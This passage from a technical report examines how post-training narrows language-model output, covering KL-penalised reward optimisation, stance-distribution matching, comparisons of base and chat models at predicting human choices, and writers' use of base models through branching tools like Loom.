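The RLHF results are less clear. Llama-3.1 chose the trained pole by default 52% of the time at a β of 5, 90% at 50 and 92% at 1,000. Longer training reduced steering on both tests. In multiple choice, steering fell faster at higher β, which means a weaker penalty, but in written answers it fell faster at lower β, with final scores of 4.31 at a β of 10 and 5.38 at 1,000.

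The multiple-choice measurements also have a problem. The researchers trained most of the models on complete answer sentences but tested them by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. After RLHF, the models put on average less than half of their probability on the two letters combined, so the test compares answers they would rarely give. This doesn't explain the result for supervised fine-tuning, because steering was no higher than 0.9% even in the six Llama-3.1 runs that still put at least 80% on the letters.

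### "Can't" or "won't"

A model might fail to take the opposing side because it can't tell which answer belongs to that side, or because it can tell but won't give that answer. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to distinguish these cases. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test. On a smaller set, it identified the opposing side's answer but didn't give it when instructed.

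They then tried to repair the collapsed versions of Llama-3.1 by training them only on recognition questions. In each prompt, they described a pole and asked the model which answer matched it, but never asked it to adopt that pole's view.

| Llama-3.1, held-out questions | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pole chosen by default | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 11% | 94% |
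| Steering | 0.9% | 95% |

Steering recovered to at least 77% in all 12 runs, and it also recovered in written answers. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it, although it dropped to 35% in the run trained toward tradition and present benefits. The repair also left about 13% of the written answers unusable, and 79% in one run.

The quick recovery suggests that "can't" is too strong. A model that had lost its understanding of the opposing view couldn't have written answers that leaned toward it. Training may instead have given the model a habit of choosing one kind of option whenever it saw two, which would make it fail the recognition test without having lost any knowledge. Recognition training would then break the habit by rewarding each option half the time. Dierking and colleagues warn that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the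 improvement may come from transfer between similar tasks.

A second experiment also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steering. It used 719 political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans gave opposite majority answers. One-sided training reduced steering from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steering to 66%, so it restored steering here too, even though a loss of recognition can't have caused the drop.

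### Why optimizing a reward narrows output

RLHF tries to raise the average reward of a model's answers without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. For a given prompt, it looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(model ‖ starting model)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved:

KL(model ‖ starting model) = sum over answers y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / P0(y))

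P(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y, and P0(y) is the starting model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The divergence is divided by β, so the penalty weakens as β rises.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

P*(y) = P0(y) × exp(β × reward(y)) / Z

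Z is the sum of P0(y) × exp(β × reward(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, multiply the objective by β and combine the logarithms. The result is

β × objective = ln Z − KL(model ‖ P*)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the model equals P*.

When two answers are compared, Z cancels out:

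new odds = starting odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend a fixed itinerary or an open one, and the reward model scores the fixed one higher by just 0.1.

| β | Odds of the fixed itinerary | Share of answers recommending the open one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |

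The reward model scores the two answers nearly equally, but at a β of 50 the open itinerary almost never appears. Christiano made this argument in words in 2022, when discussing why text-davinci-002 kept producing the number 97. The equation also has the same form as the earlier calculation with sample reviews, with the starting odds as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the same comparison in its title.

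The same amplification can turn a majority in the training labels into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Dierking and colleagues trained some reward models on data in which 25% of the questions had the opposite label, and these still preferred the majority's side on most questions. At a β of 1,000, the resulting language models chose that side 93% of the time, about as often as when the labels were unanimous. With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70%.

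The formula accounts for default collapse but not steerability loss, because it treats each prompt separately. "Plan my trip" and "Plan my trip for someone who hates plans" are different prompts, and a reward for one answer to the first doesn't affect the best answer to the second. A real network loses steerability because it uses the same parameters for both, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to the other. This may be why recognition training could repair steering while leaving most of the default unchanged.

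### Is collapse built in?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimizing this objective successfully often removes variety. The paper describes a penalty weight of 0.001 as common. It calls that weight β, the inverse of the β used here, so 0.001 corresponds to a β of 1,000 in this report. A reward difference of 0.1 then gives odds of more than 10^43 to 1 in favor of the higher-reward answer, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would produce only one kind of answer.

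Equal rewards don't restore the balance either. If two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β, so an answer that started out 15 times less likely than the other stays that way.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model had favored. The formula predicts that equal rewards would preserve the starting odds, so training on a limited number of samples must have caused some of this collapse.

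*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty "prevents mode collapse" because, if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the solution. That is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. But an answer that comes up once in 10^43 tries will never be seen in practice, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who wants that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical description, in which maximizing average reward creates pressure toward collapse and the penalty only resists it.

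"Designed to" is still a little strong, because a small enough β or a small enough reward difference leaves several answers likely. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that changing the rewards can fix the objective. Their method picks one good answer as an anchor and raises the rewards of the other good answers just enough to cancel their lower starting probabilities. With this change, many runs of the number experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

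They also tried the method on creative requests. The average number of distinct answers was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after two ordinary kinds of reinforcement learning, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the adjusted rewards. Ordinary training hardly reduced variety here, and since each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, only the increase to 4.6 stands out.

### What happens at each stage of real post-training

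The formula describes the result of perfect training, but developers stop well before that point. Karouzos and colleagues report results for OLMo 3 models, whose reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, which corresponds to an infinite β. In theory, such training leaves only the answers with the highest reward, with the same relative odds as before training. But the versions trained only with reinforcement learning still gave many wrong answers, and they kept 93% of the base model's variety.

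Most of the loss of variety came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning for the reasoning model and during both fine-tuning and DPO for the ordinary chat model. The chat model learned from a wider range of sources but ended with about as little variety as the reasoning model, so broader data may delay the loss without preventing it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives a reason why fine-tuning can do more damage than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning shifts the model's probability toward the training examples, taking some of it from older behavior. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, and can make some of them more likely without disturbing the rest. The versions of OLMo 3 trained only with reinforcement learning also achieved less, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model.

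Variety also depended on the type of reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, compared with 88% for versions rewarded for working code. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also measured variety and found that it fell at every stage, from the base model through fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning. So the order of the stages doesn't show which one reduces variety the most.

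The reasoning model's largest losses included a 78% drop in variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. Making the model answer without reasoning first restored at most a little of the variety on any task.

However, less varied text can still present several viewpoints. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on contested yes-or-no questions. The base model usually argued for one side, but not always the same one. The chat model's answers were more alike, and most of them presented both sides. A reader who sees only one answer might therefore learn more about the disagreement from the chat model. Ordinary post-training can narrow a model toward even-handedness, so Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training is a deliberately extreme case.

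### Setting a target for the mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the benefits of reward optimization without losing one side of a disagreement. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and a second penalty keeps the model near that target:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(model ‖ starting model) − (1/η) × KL(mix of perspectives ‖ target mix)

A smaller η makes the new penalty stronger. The researchers prove that the ideal solution changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers with the same perspective, the reward still determines which are most likely.

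In the itinerary example, a β of 50 turned even odds into 148 to 1. If the target is an even split and η is 1, the odds are only 1.1 to 1, and raising β further hardly changes them. But a large enough reward difference can still move the odds far from the target. With a difference of 5 instead of 0.1, they would be more than 100 to 1.

The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One language model judges which prompts involve the chosen value dimension, and a second rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two poles. Training then increases the reward for answers whose position has been too rare recently and reduces it for those whose position has been too common.

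To reduce sampling, the method compares the target with the mix of views across all relevant prompts, not with the mix for each prompt. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target for uncertainty avoidance by recommending a fixed plan to everyone who asks about a trip and an open-ended one to everyone who asks about a school project. Dierking and colleagues consider the overall mix the more natural goal because how often each view appears across many requests is what matters in deployment. But users who all ask the same question could still get the same side every time.

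So far they have tested the method in two runs, both starting from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix for another.

| | Rewarded pole chosen by default | Distance from the target mix (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward competition, set a target for power distance | 43% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Reward enjoyment, set a target for individualism | 82% → 91% | 1.12 → 0.67 |

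Both runs moved toward their targets without reaching them. In the second run, most of the improvement came from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. That run's two goals partly conflicted because many questions about individualism also involve enjoyment. The same language model judged the answers during training and in the final test, so some of the progress may be specific to that judge.

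Someone also has to choose the target. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes it from survey data on what people value, while Dierking and colleagues leave the choice to the developer. Their method controls only the default mix of views, and they haven't yet tested whether a model trained this way will still take a particular side when a user asks.

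## Predicting what people choose

Researchers in psychology, economics and political science have started using language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. This gives an unusually clean test of steering, because the output can be compared with what real people chose, including choices made by mistake or out of resentment, and nobody has to judge whether it is good.

Three large studies compared how well base and chat-tuned models predict people's choices. Base models did much better in repeated games and slightly better across a collection of psychology experiments, but chat-tuned models did better overall on a benchmark of surveys and judgments. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers posed the questions.

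### Putting a survey question to a base model

With a base model, even a survey question has to be part of a document in which an answer comes next. The *Guide* to base models for QSTN, a software library that runs surveys on language models, demonstrates this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The question is what the respondent would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon, and the lettered options are reading a book, taking a walk, cooking a meal and listening to music.

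When the prompt ended after the options, the model added a remark about answering each option with a percentage, apparently continuing a description of the survey. Ending the prompt partway through an answer fixes this. After "Answer: (", the obvious next token is a letter, and the model produced "A". The program then stops at the closing parenthesis. The model also produced "A" when the prompt ended with "Participant response:" and an opening double angle bracket, as in the transcript of an experiment.

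A single letter says little about a population, so researchers often read the probabilities of all the letters instead. In the example these were 66% for the book, 23% for the walk, 5% for the meal and 6% for the music. The usual calculation ignores every token that isn't a valid answer:

predicted share for an option = P(that option's token) / sum of P over all the options' tokens

If a model gives "accept" 54%, "reject" 36% and everything else 10%, its predicted chance of acceptance is 54/90, or 60%.

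This calculation means little if the valid answers get too little probability. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, normally ended their prompts with an unfinished line of structured data that had a slot for the decision. When they used a looser ending, such as "Answer:" without the parenthesis, the share of probability on valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

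Models also favor certain letters and positions whatever the options are. The book came first in the list, so its letter or position may account for some of its 66%. A careful researcher repeats the question with the options in a different order. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoid letters. They write the opening of an interview, mention the participant's background in an earlier exchange, and let the base model answer in its own words. A second model then sorts the answers into the survey's categories. This removes the bias toward letters, but the second model can sort answers incorrectly. Its agreement with a human expert was only fairly good (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

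### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of models, each pairing a base model with a chat-tuned model from the same developer. The models came from 23 families and had from about 0.1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Both models in each pair predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four types of game.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base wins | Tuned wins |
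|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale, even of bad goods | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Whether to cooperate, or which of two options to coordinate on | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

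The people were playing against language models. In the first three games they didn't know this, and in the fourth they knew only that it was possible.

For each decision, the model's prompt contained the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. The researchers correlated the model's predicted chance of acceptance, calculated as above, with the actual decisions, coded as 1 or 0. Base models had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

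The 120 pairs and four games allowed 480 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won 380 of the 480 comparisons, or 79% instead of 91%. The 235 comparisons left after filtering aren't all independent, because some pairs share a model.

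Even the more accurate models predicted people's choices only moderately well, and none reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 and the tuned version −0.03. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 0.39 and −0.27, so the tuned version tended to predict acceptance where people refused. A perfect correlation was not possible, because someone facing a borderline offer might accept or refuse it.

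Shapira and colleagues checked whether the prompt format explained the result. In the main comparison, base models received plain text, and tuned models received text with the conversation markup they were trained on. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both were given plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both were given the markup, which the base models had never been trained on.

The researchers also tried 14 versions of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation. Some asked the model to predict what a human would do, and others gave it the persona of a novice, an expert in behavioral economics, or someone fair-minded, selfish or guided by gut feeling. Four versions failed because too few pairs gave valid answers. In the other ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, including 100 of 106 with the selfish persona. If tuning had only shifted the model's default toward agreeable deals,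 telling it to be selfish should have shifted it back. The result looks more like the steerability loss that Dierking and colleagues produced with one-sided training, although the base models also received the persona and may have used it better.

### Endorsed and observed behavior

The base models' advantage disappeared when there was no history to read. The researchers tested this in the first round of three of the games and on two other datasets. One contained 2,416 games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions. The other contained 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

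| Test | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, round 1 | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, round 2 onward | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, round 1 | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, round 2 onward | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, round 1 | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, round 2 onward | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The tuned models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games, winning on all 12 types, and by 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. They also led in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but only the bargaining lead is too large to be chance.

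Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing normative theories, which describe how people should act, from descriptive ones, which describe how they do act. Human raters reward answers they approve of, so a tuned model learns to predict behavior that people endorse. Its predictions work for a single simple decision, where people stay fairly close to normative theory. Over many rounds, people bluff, retaliate and remember who lied to them, and a model trained on approval underestimates how likely people are to do these things.

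Their best evidence concerns the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Tuning moved the predictions closer to the equilibrium, which in these games also brought them closer to people's choices.

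The reversal rules out the simple explanation that tuning just damages the model, because a damaged model wouldn't do better on lotteries. But "normative" here covers both the fairness and cooperation that raters approve of and equilibrium play, which can be quite ruthless. These often conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, although both would do better by cooperating. Moving closer to equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that the raters' approval caused the change. Training on textbook problems with correct answers could have the same effect.

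Another explanation predicts the same table without involving approval. From the second round onward, the prompt contains the person's own earlier choices, which work like the examples in a few-shot prompt. Sorensen and colleagues had already found that base models generally make better use of examples when predicting a particular person. One-shot games and lotteries offer no such examples.

One could separate the two explanations by looking only at games in which everybody behaved well throughout. Tuned models should keep up with base models there if approval is what matters, but still fall behind if the use of history is. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

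### Psych-201

The Psych-201 dataset contains data from hundreds of psychology experiments, mostly as complete transcripts of individual participants' sessions. It covers 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces the dataset and uses a reserved part of it to compare base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models.

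In one of the experiments, participants see a compound word and press one key if it exists in English and another if it doesn't. The participant in the published example correctly rejected "bunkpunk" and accepted "bloodshed", but also rejected "seaplane". A model trained well on English will give the right answer to "seaplane" a high probability, but to predict this person it also has to leave some probability for the mistake.

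The score is the average negative log-likelihood of people's responses, so lower is better. Sorensen and colleagues used the same loss. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.557, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's responses was about 21%.

Binz and colleagues compared model versions using Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values. Instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11 on average, training to reason by 0.14, and training to process images by 0.07.

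These effects are below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If two bell curves lie 0.11 standard deviations apart, a random value from the higher one is larger than a random value from the lower one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for identical curves. At 0.14, it is larger 54% of the time. But the base version was ahead in almost every direct comparison. The main results use plain text because post-trained models did even worse with their own conversation markup, so the format didn't cause the result.

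The contrast with the repeated games is large, partly because of how results were measured. Counting wins ignores the margin of victory, so a small but consistent difference can produce a lopsided score. But the gaps in bargaining were also wide. Psych-201 also includes many tasks, such as judging whether a word exists, in which neither reputation nor revenge matters.

The gap has widened in newer models from Alibaba's Qwen series.

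| Generation | Loss from instruction tuning (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap didn't come from recent pretraining making them worse. Binz and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in post-training. They report this trend for only one developer, and other companies' methods may differ.

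Overconfidence can't be the whole reason that tuned models have a higher loss when predicting people's choices. It raises the loss when someone makes an unlikely choice, but if tuning had only sharpened the probabilities, each model's most likely response would have stayed the same, and so would its accuracy. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in experiments with a fixed set of choices, so tuning had changed some models' most likely responses.

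The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. For language, they point out that a base model is a model of human language and little else, and that post-training shifts it toward other goals.

An early study, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, by Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, reached the opposite conclusion. It tested the original GPT-3 davinci, an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version on subject-verb agreement, sentence acceptability and knowledge of everyday events. Most people agree about which verb form fits a sentence, so a model that made fewer errors may have looked more human on these tasks. GPT-3 also made more errors than a 2026 base model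 does, so tuning had more to correct.

### Describing the participant

A popular way to steer a simulation is to tell the model who the person is. Binz and colleagues put a short interview about the participant's age, gender, nationality and education before the transcript. They added clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores when available.

This barely changed the predictions. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, with no useful gain for base or instruction-tuned models. The result was the same in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

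This may be because the transcript contains dozens of the participant's own responses by the middle of a session, and someone's last twenty choices probably predict the next one better than their age does. The descriptions might matter more for the first few responses, but the published averages cover whole sessions, so they wouldn't show this.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this explanation. The benchmark includes a 50-item personality questionnaire. Claude Opus 5 predicted a person's answer to an item correctly 30.7% of the time when given only the item and the person's demographic details, and 49.0% of the time when given the person's answers to all the other items.

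Descriptions can still be useful for simulating groups. A description can shift the average of a thousand simulated answers in the right direction while barely helping to predict who gives which answer. That might be enough for a pollster, but not for a teacher who wants to anticipate one student's mistakes.

### Where people agree and where they don't

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is more favorable to chat-tuned models. It combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and risky choices. The 45 models tested had to predict how a group's answers were distributed, rather than what any one person would say.

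The scoring starts from the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move for the predicted spread to match the real one:

distance = ½ × sum over options of |predicted share − actual share|

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of an even guess)

Suppose 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would do nothing. An even guess of 50% has a distance of 0.20. A model that predicts 60% has a distance of 0.10 and scores 50. A model that predicts 95% has a distance of 0.25 and scores −25, which means it did worse than the even guess.

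Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, while the best ordinary base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Above 10 billion parameters, tuned models usually scored higher than their own base versions.

| Model | Base | Chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

The result depended heavily on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. On questions with strong agreement, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and then became a loss. On two-option questions, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24, so base models did better only when the minority was larger than about a quarter.

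A statistical analysis estimated that tuning raised scores overall. Tuning made the predictions less spread out, which lowered scores by an estimated 1.74, but its other effects raised them by an estimated 6.46. Hu and colleagues think these other effects mostly reflect better instruction following.

Some of the base models' success on divisive questions may come from the scoring method rather than skill. The benchmark divides a model's distance from people's answers by the average distance of an even guess across the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly. A model that spreads its answers evenly because it can't predict the result will therefore score 100 on a question that splits people evenly. Base models' predictions tend to be more even, so they would score somewhat higher on such questions without any knowledge of the people.

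The best models, all chat-tuned, did very badly on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, often worse than an even guess. This fits the idea that tuning favors behavior people endorse. However, the models also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which is harder to explain that way.

### Answering as a person or estimating the percentages

Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to write down the percentage of the group that would choose each option. This was reasonable, because written percentages gave better results for every tuned model they checked, and many of those models scored far below zero when judged by token probabilities. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both kinds of model, as did Binz and colleagues. This difference in method could explain much of the conflict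 between the studies.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the idea directly with three pairs of models and 59 questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey. In the emulation task, the model answers as an individual many times and the researchers add up the answers. In the estimation task, the model states what percentage of people would choose each answer. They repeated both tasks for the whole population and for six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and people with high incomes. The table gives the average total variation distance, where lower is better. Guessing an equal percentage for every answer scored 0.271.

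| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in all 21 comparisons, while the two larger tuned models were better at estimation. Jang and colleagues had found the same split in GPT-4o, which could state a set of probabilities accurately but couldn't sample from it.

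The base models' emulation beat the even guess in only 11 of 21 cases. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for near misses such as "somewhat agree" in place of "strongly agree", it beat the even guess in 20 of 21. The base models also preserved the differences between groups better. They shrank them to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them, apparently exaggerating the views of groups such as Republicans.

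Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may be answering as an assistant playing a respondent, or that post-training might narrow the range of answers without involving any character. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) located the loss of spread within post-training. The models read descriptions, each about 60 words long, of real respondents to the World Values Survey and predicted their answers to six questions in twelve countries. The spread of predicted answers was 1.22 times the human spread for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.59 times after supervised fine-tuning on instructions. Accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%, so neither version was very good at telling individuals apart.

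A large chat-tuned model is the practical choice for someone who only needs the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimation distance of 0.142 on the Pew questions, well below any of the open models, and companies don't release base versions of models like it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of such estimates as a number of real people surveyed. On 208 questions that pollsters had asked only once, the best model's estimates were worth 28 respondents. On 38 recurring questions they were worth 75, perhaps because earlier results were in the training data. Estimates worth a few dozen respondents are useful for a pilot study but wouldn't replace a national poll.

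### Post-training on human choices

Whether further training makes a model more or less human depends mainly on the training's goal, so the results for chat-tuned models don't apply to every kind of training. Centaur is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data, its predictions improved by 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the average loss from training to reason.

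Centaur's gains carry over unevenly to other material. On SimBench it scored 8.5, while the base model it came from scored 1.2 and the chat version scored 16.6. Centaur did relatively well on questions that divide people, and the chat version did relatively well on questions where people agree. Minitaur, a smaller model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 14.5, higher than both the base (4.1) and chat (−0.2) versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

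In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues ranked 20 models on economic games, the personality questionnaire and several other tasks, with separate rankings for predicting individuals and for matching the distribution of answers across a population. Centaur came second at matching populations but only 18th at predicting individuals. On average, the spread of its answers was 0.93 times the human spread, while the figure for the leading chat-tuned models was between 0.53 and 0.70. Claude Opus 5 ranked first for individuals and third for populations, although its figure was only 0.53. Its averages were closer to the human ones, which can make up for a lack of variety.

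The benchmark also qualifies the findings on repeated games. In one task, models predicted a person's next move from that person's earlier rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 was off by 17.7 on average, Centaur by 23.3 and the chat-tuned Llama 3.3 70B by 27.0. Centaur beat a chat-tuned model of its own size, as Shapira and colleagues' results would suggest, but did worse than the much newer Claude Opus 5. Huang and colleagues tested no plain base models, so we can't tell from their results whether the base version of Claude Opus 5 would have done better.

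Training on human data doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of answers either. Ziaei trained models on real answers to the World Values Survey. The most accurate model, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers, rose to 57.9% accuracy but kept only half of the human spread, and only 11% among Nigerian respondents. Raising the temperature to 1 changed fewer than 4% of its predictions. With the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, training on such pairs reduced the spread from 0.73 to 0.62 of the human level, while supervised fine-tuning on people's answers reduced it only to 0.68. A reward designed to match the human distribution reduced it most, to 0.21.

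Huang and colleagues had more success with a wider range of data. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model and Llama 3.3 70B on about 649,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. Fine-tuning improved the match with the population's spread of answers by 46% to 63%, and predictions of individuals by 4% to 12%. They suggest that matching a population is easier because the model doesn't have to predict which person gives which answer.

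## Writers who work with base models

Writers judge for themselves whether a short story is good, since there is no survey to check it against. They often read several versions and can throw most of them away, so variety matters more here than in most of the earlier comparisons, and reliability matters less. Almost everyone who writes with AI uses a chat-tuned model, but some writers have concluded that base models suit them better.

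### Setting up a situation

Janus, who tested text-davinci-002 for mode collapse, describes a base model as a simulator. On this view, the model is more like the laws of physics than a person, since the laws of physics determine what happens next from the current state of the world. For the model, that state is the text so far. The model predicts a token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Janus uses "simulacrum" for anything simulated through the text, such as a character, a narrator or a computer program printing its results. A simulated character can have goals or be stupid without the same being true of the model.

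This is close to the mixture of writers described earlier, except that the process producing the text doesn't have to be a writer and can change from one line to the next. Gwern has compared the model to an actor who cares only about playing roles, while Janus sees no evidence of an actor behind the roles. Both descriptions suggest that someone writing a story should set up circumstances in which the text they want would naturally come next. If the result is bad, different circumstances may still produce a good one.

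A base model's mistakes also become part of the context for what it writes next. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes what can happen when GPT-3 writes a Victorian story and a character takes out a cell phone. A human author who wrote that would probably be writing about a dream or a simulation, so the model continues the story as one, and the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world.

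Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, distinguish two things a passage leaves open: what will happen next, and what is already true but unstated, such as whether the hero's mysterious mentor is good or evil. Sampling many continuations of the passage exposes both, and may show a writer that a point they thought they had settled is still ambiguous.

### Choosing instead of asking

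Janus developed a writing program called Loom for this way of working. It goes as follows:

1. The writer types an opening and requests several continuations, each perhaps a sentence or a paragraph long.
2. The program displays them as branches of a tree, all growing from the end of the opening.
3. The writer picks one, or requests more.
4. The writer edits the chosen passage if it needs it.
5. The passage joins the context, and the writer branches again from its end or returns to an earlier point.

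*Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a version of Loom for the note-taking program, generates a set of continuations with one keystroke. The original, socketteer's *loom*, also lets a writer rearrange the tree of continuations and combine it with other trees.

A writer who wants a ghost story in which nobody mentions the ghost might start with "We set four places for dinner."

| Round | Continuations | Chosen |
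|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) Then Dad took one away. (b) The ghost sat down in the fourth chair. (c) Preheat the oven to 180 degrees. (d) We set four places for dinner. | a |
| 2 | (a) He was sad because my brother was dead. (b) Chapter Two. (c) He put back the fork. (d) "Just us three," he said. | c |
| 3 | (a) The fork began to glow. (b) In the morning it was in the sink. (c) Nobody liked the fork. (d) Then he took the fork away. | b |

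The writer finishes by adding "with egg on it" to the last line. The writer never gave the model an instruction. Rejecting the ghost in the fourth chair took the place of the instruction "don't mention the ghost", and each restrained sentence the writer accepted made another one more likely.

The writer read twelve continuations and made three choices and one edit to get three sentences. With four continuations to choose from each time, there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences of choices. To write a 1,000-word story this way, 25 words at a time, the writer would make 40 choices and read 4,000 words. Larger sets give the writer more control but take longer to read. If a fifth of continuations have a quality the writer wants, a set of four will include at least one of them 59% of the time, and a set of ten 89% of the time.

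Reynolds and McDonell suggest branching only where several tokens are plausible, because a model often gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing a different token there produces nonsense. The program takes distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, so it creates many branches where the next token is uncertain and only one where a single token passes the threshold alone.

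### Who wrote it?

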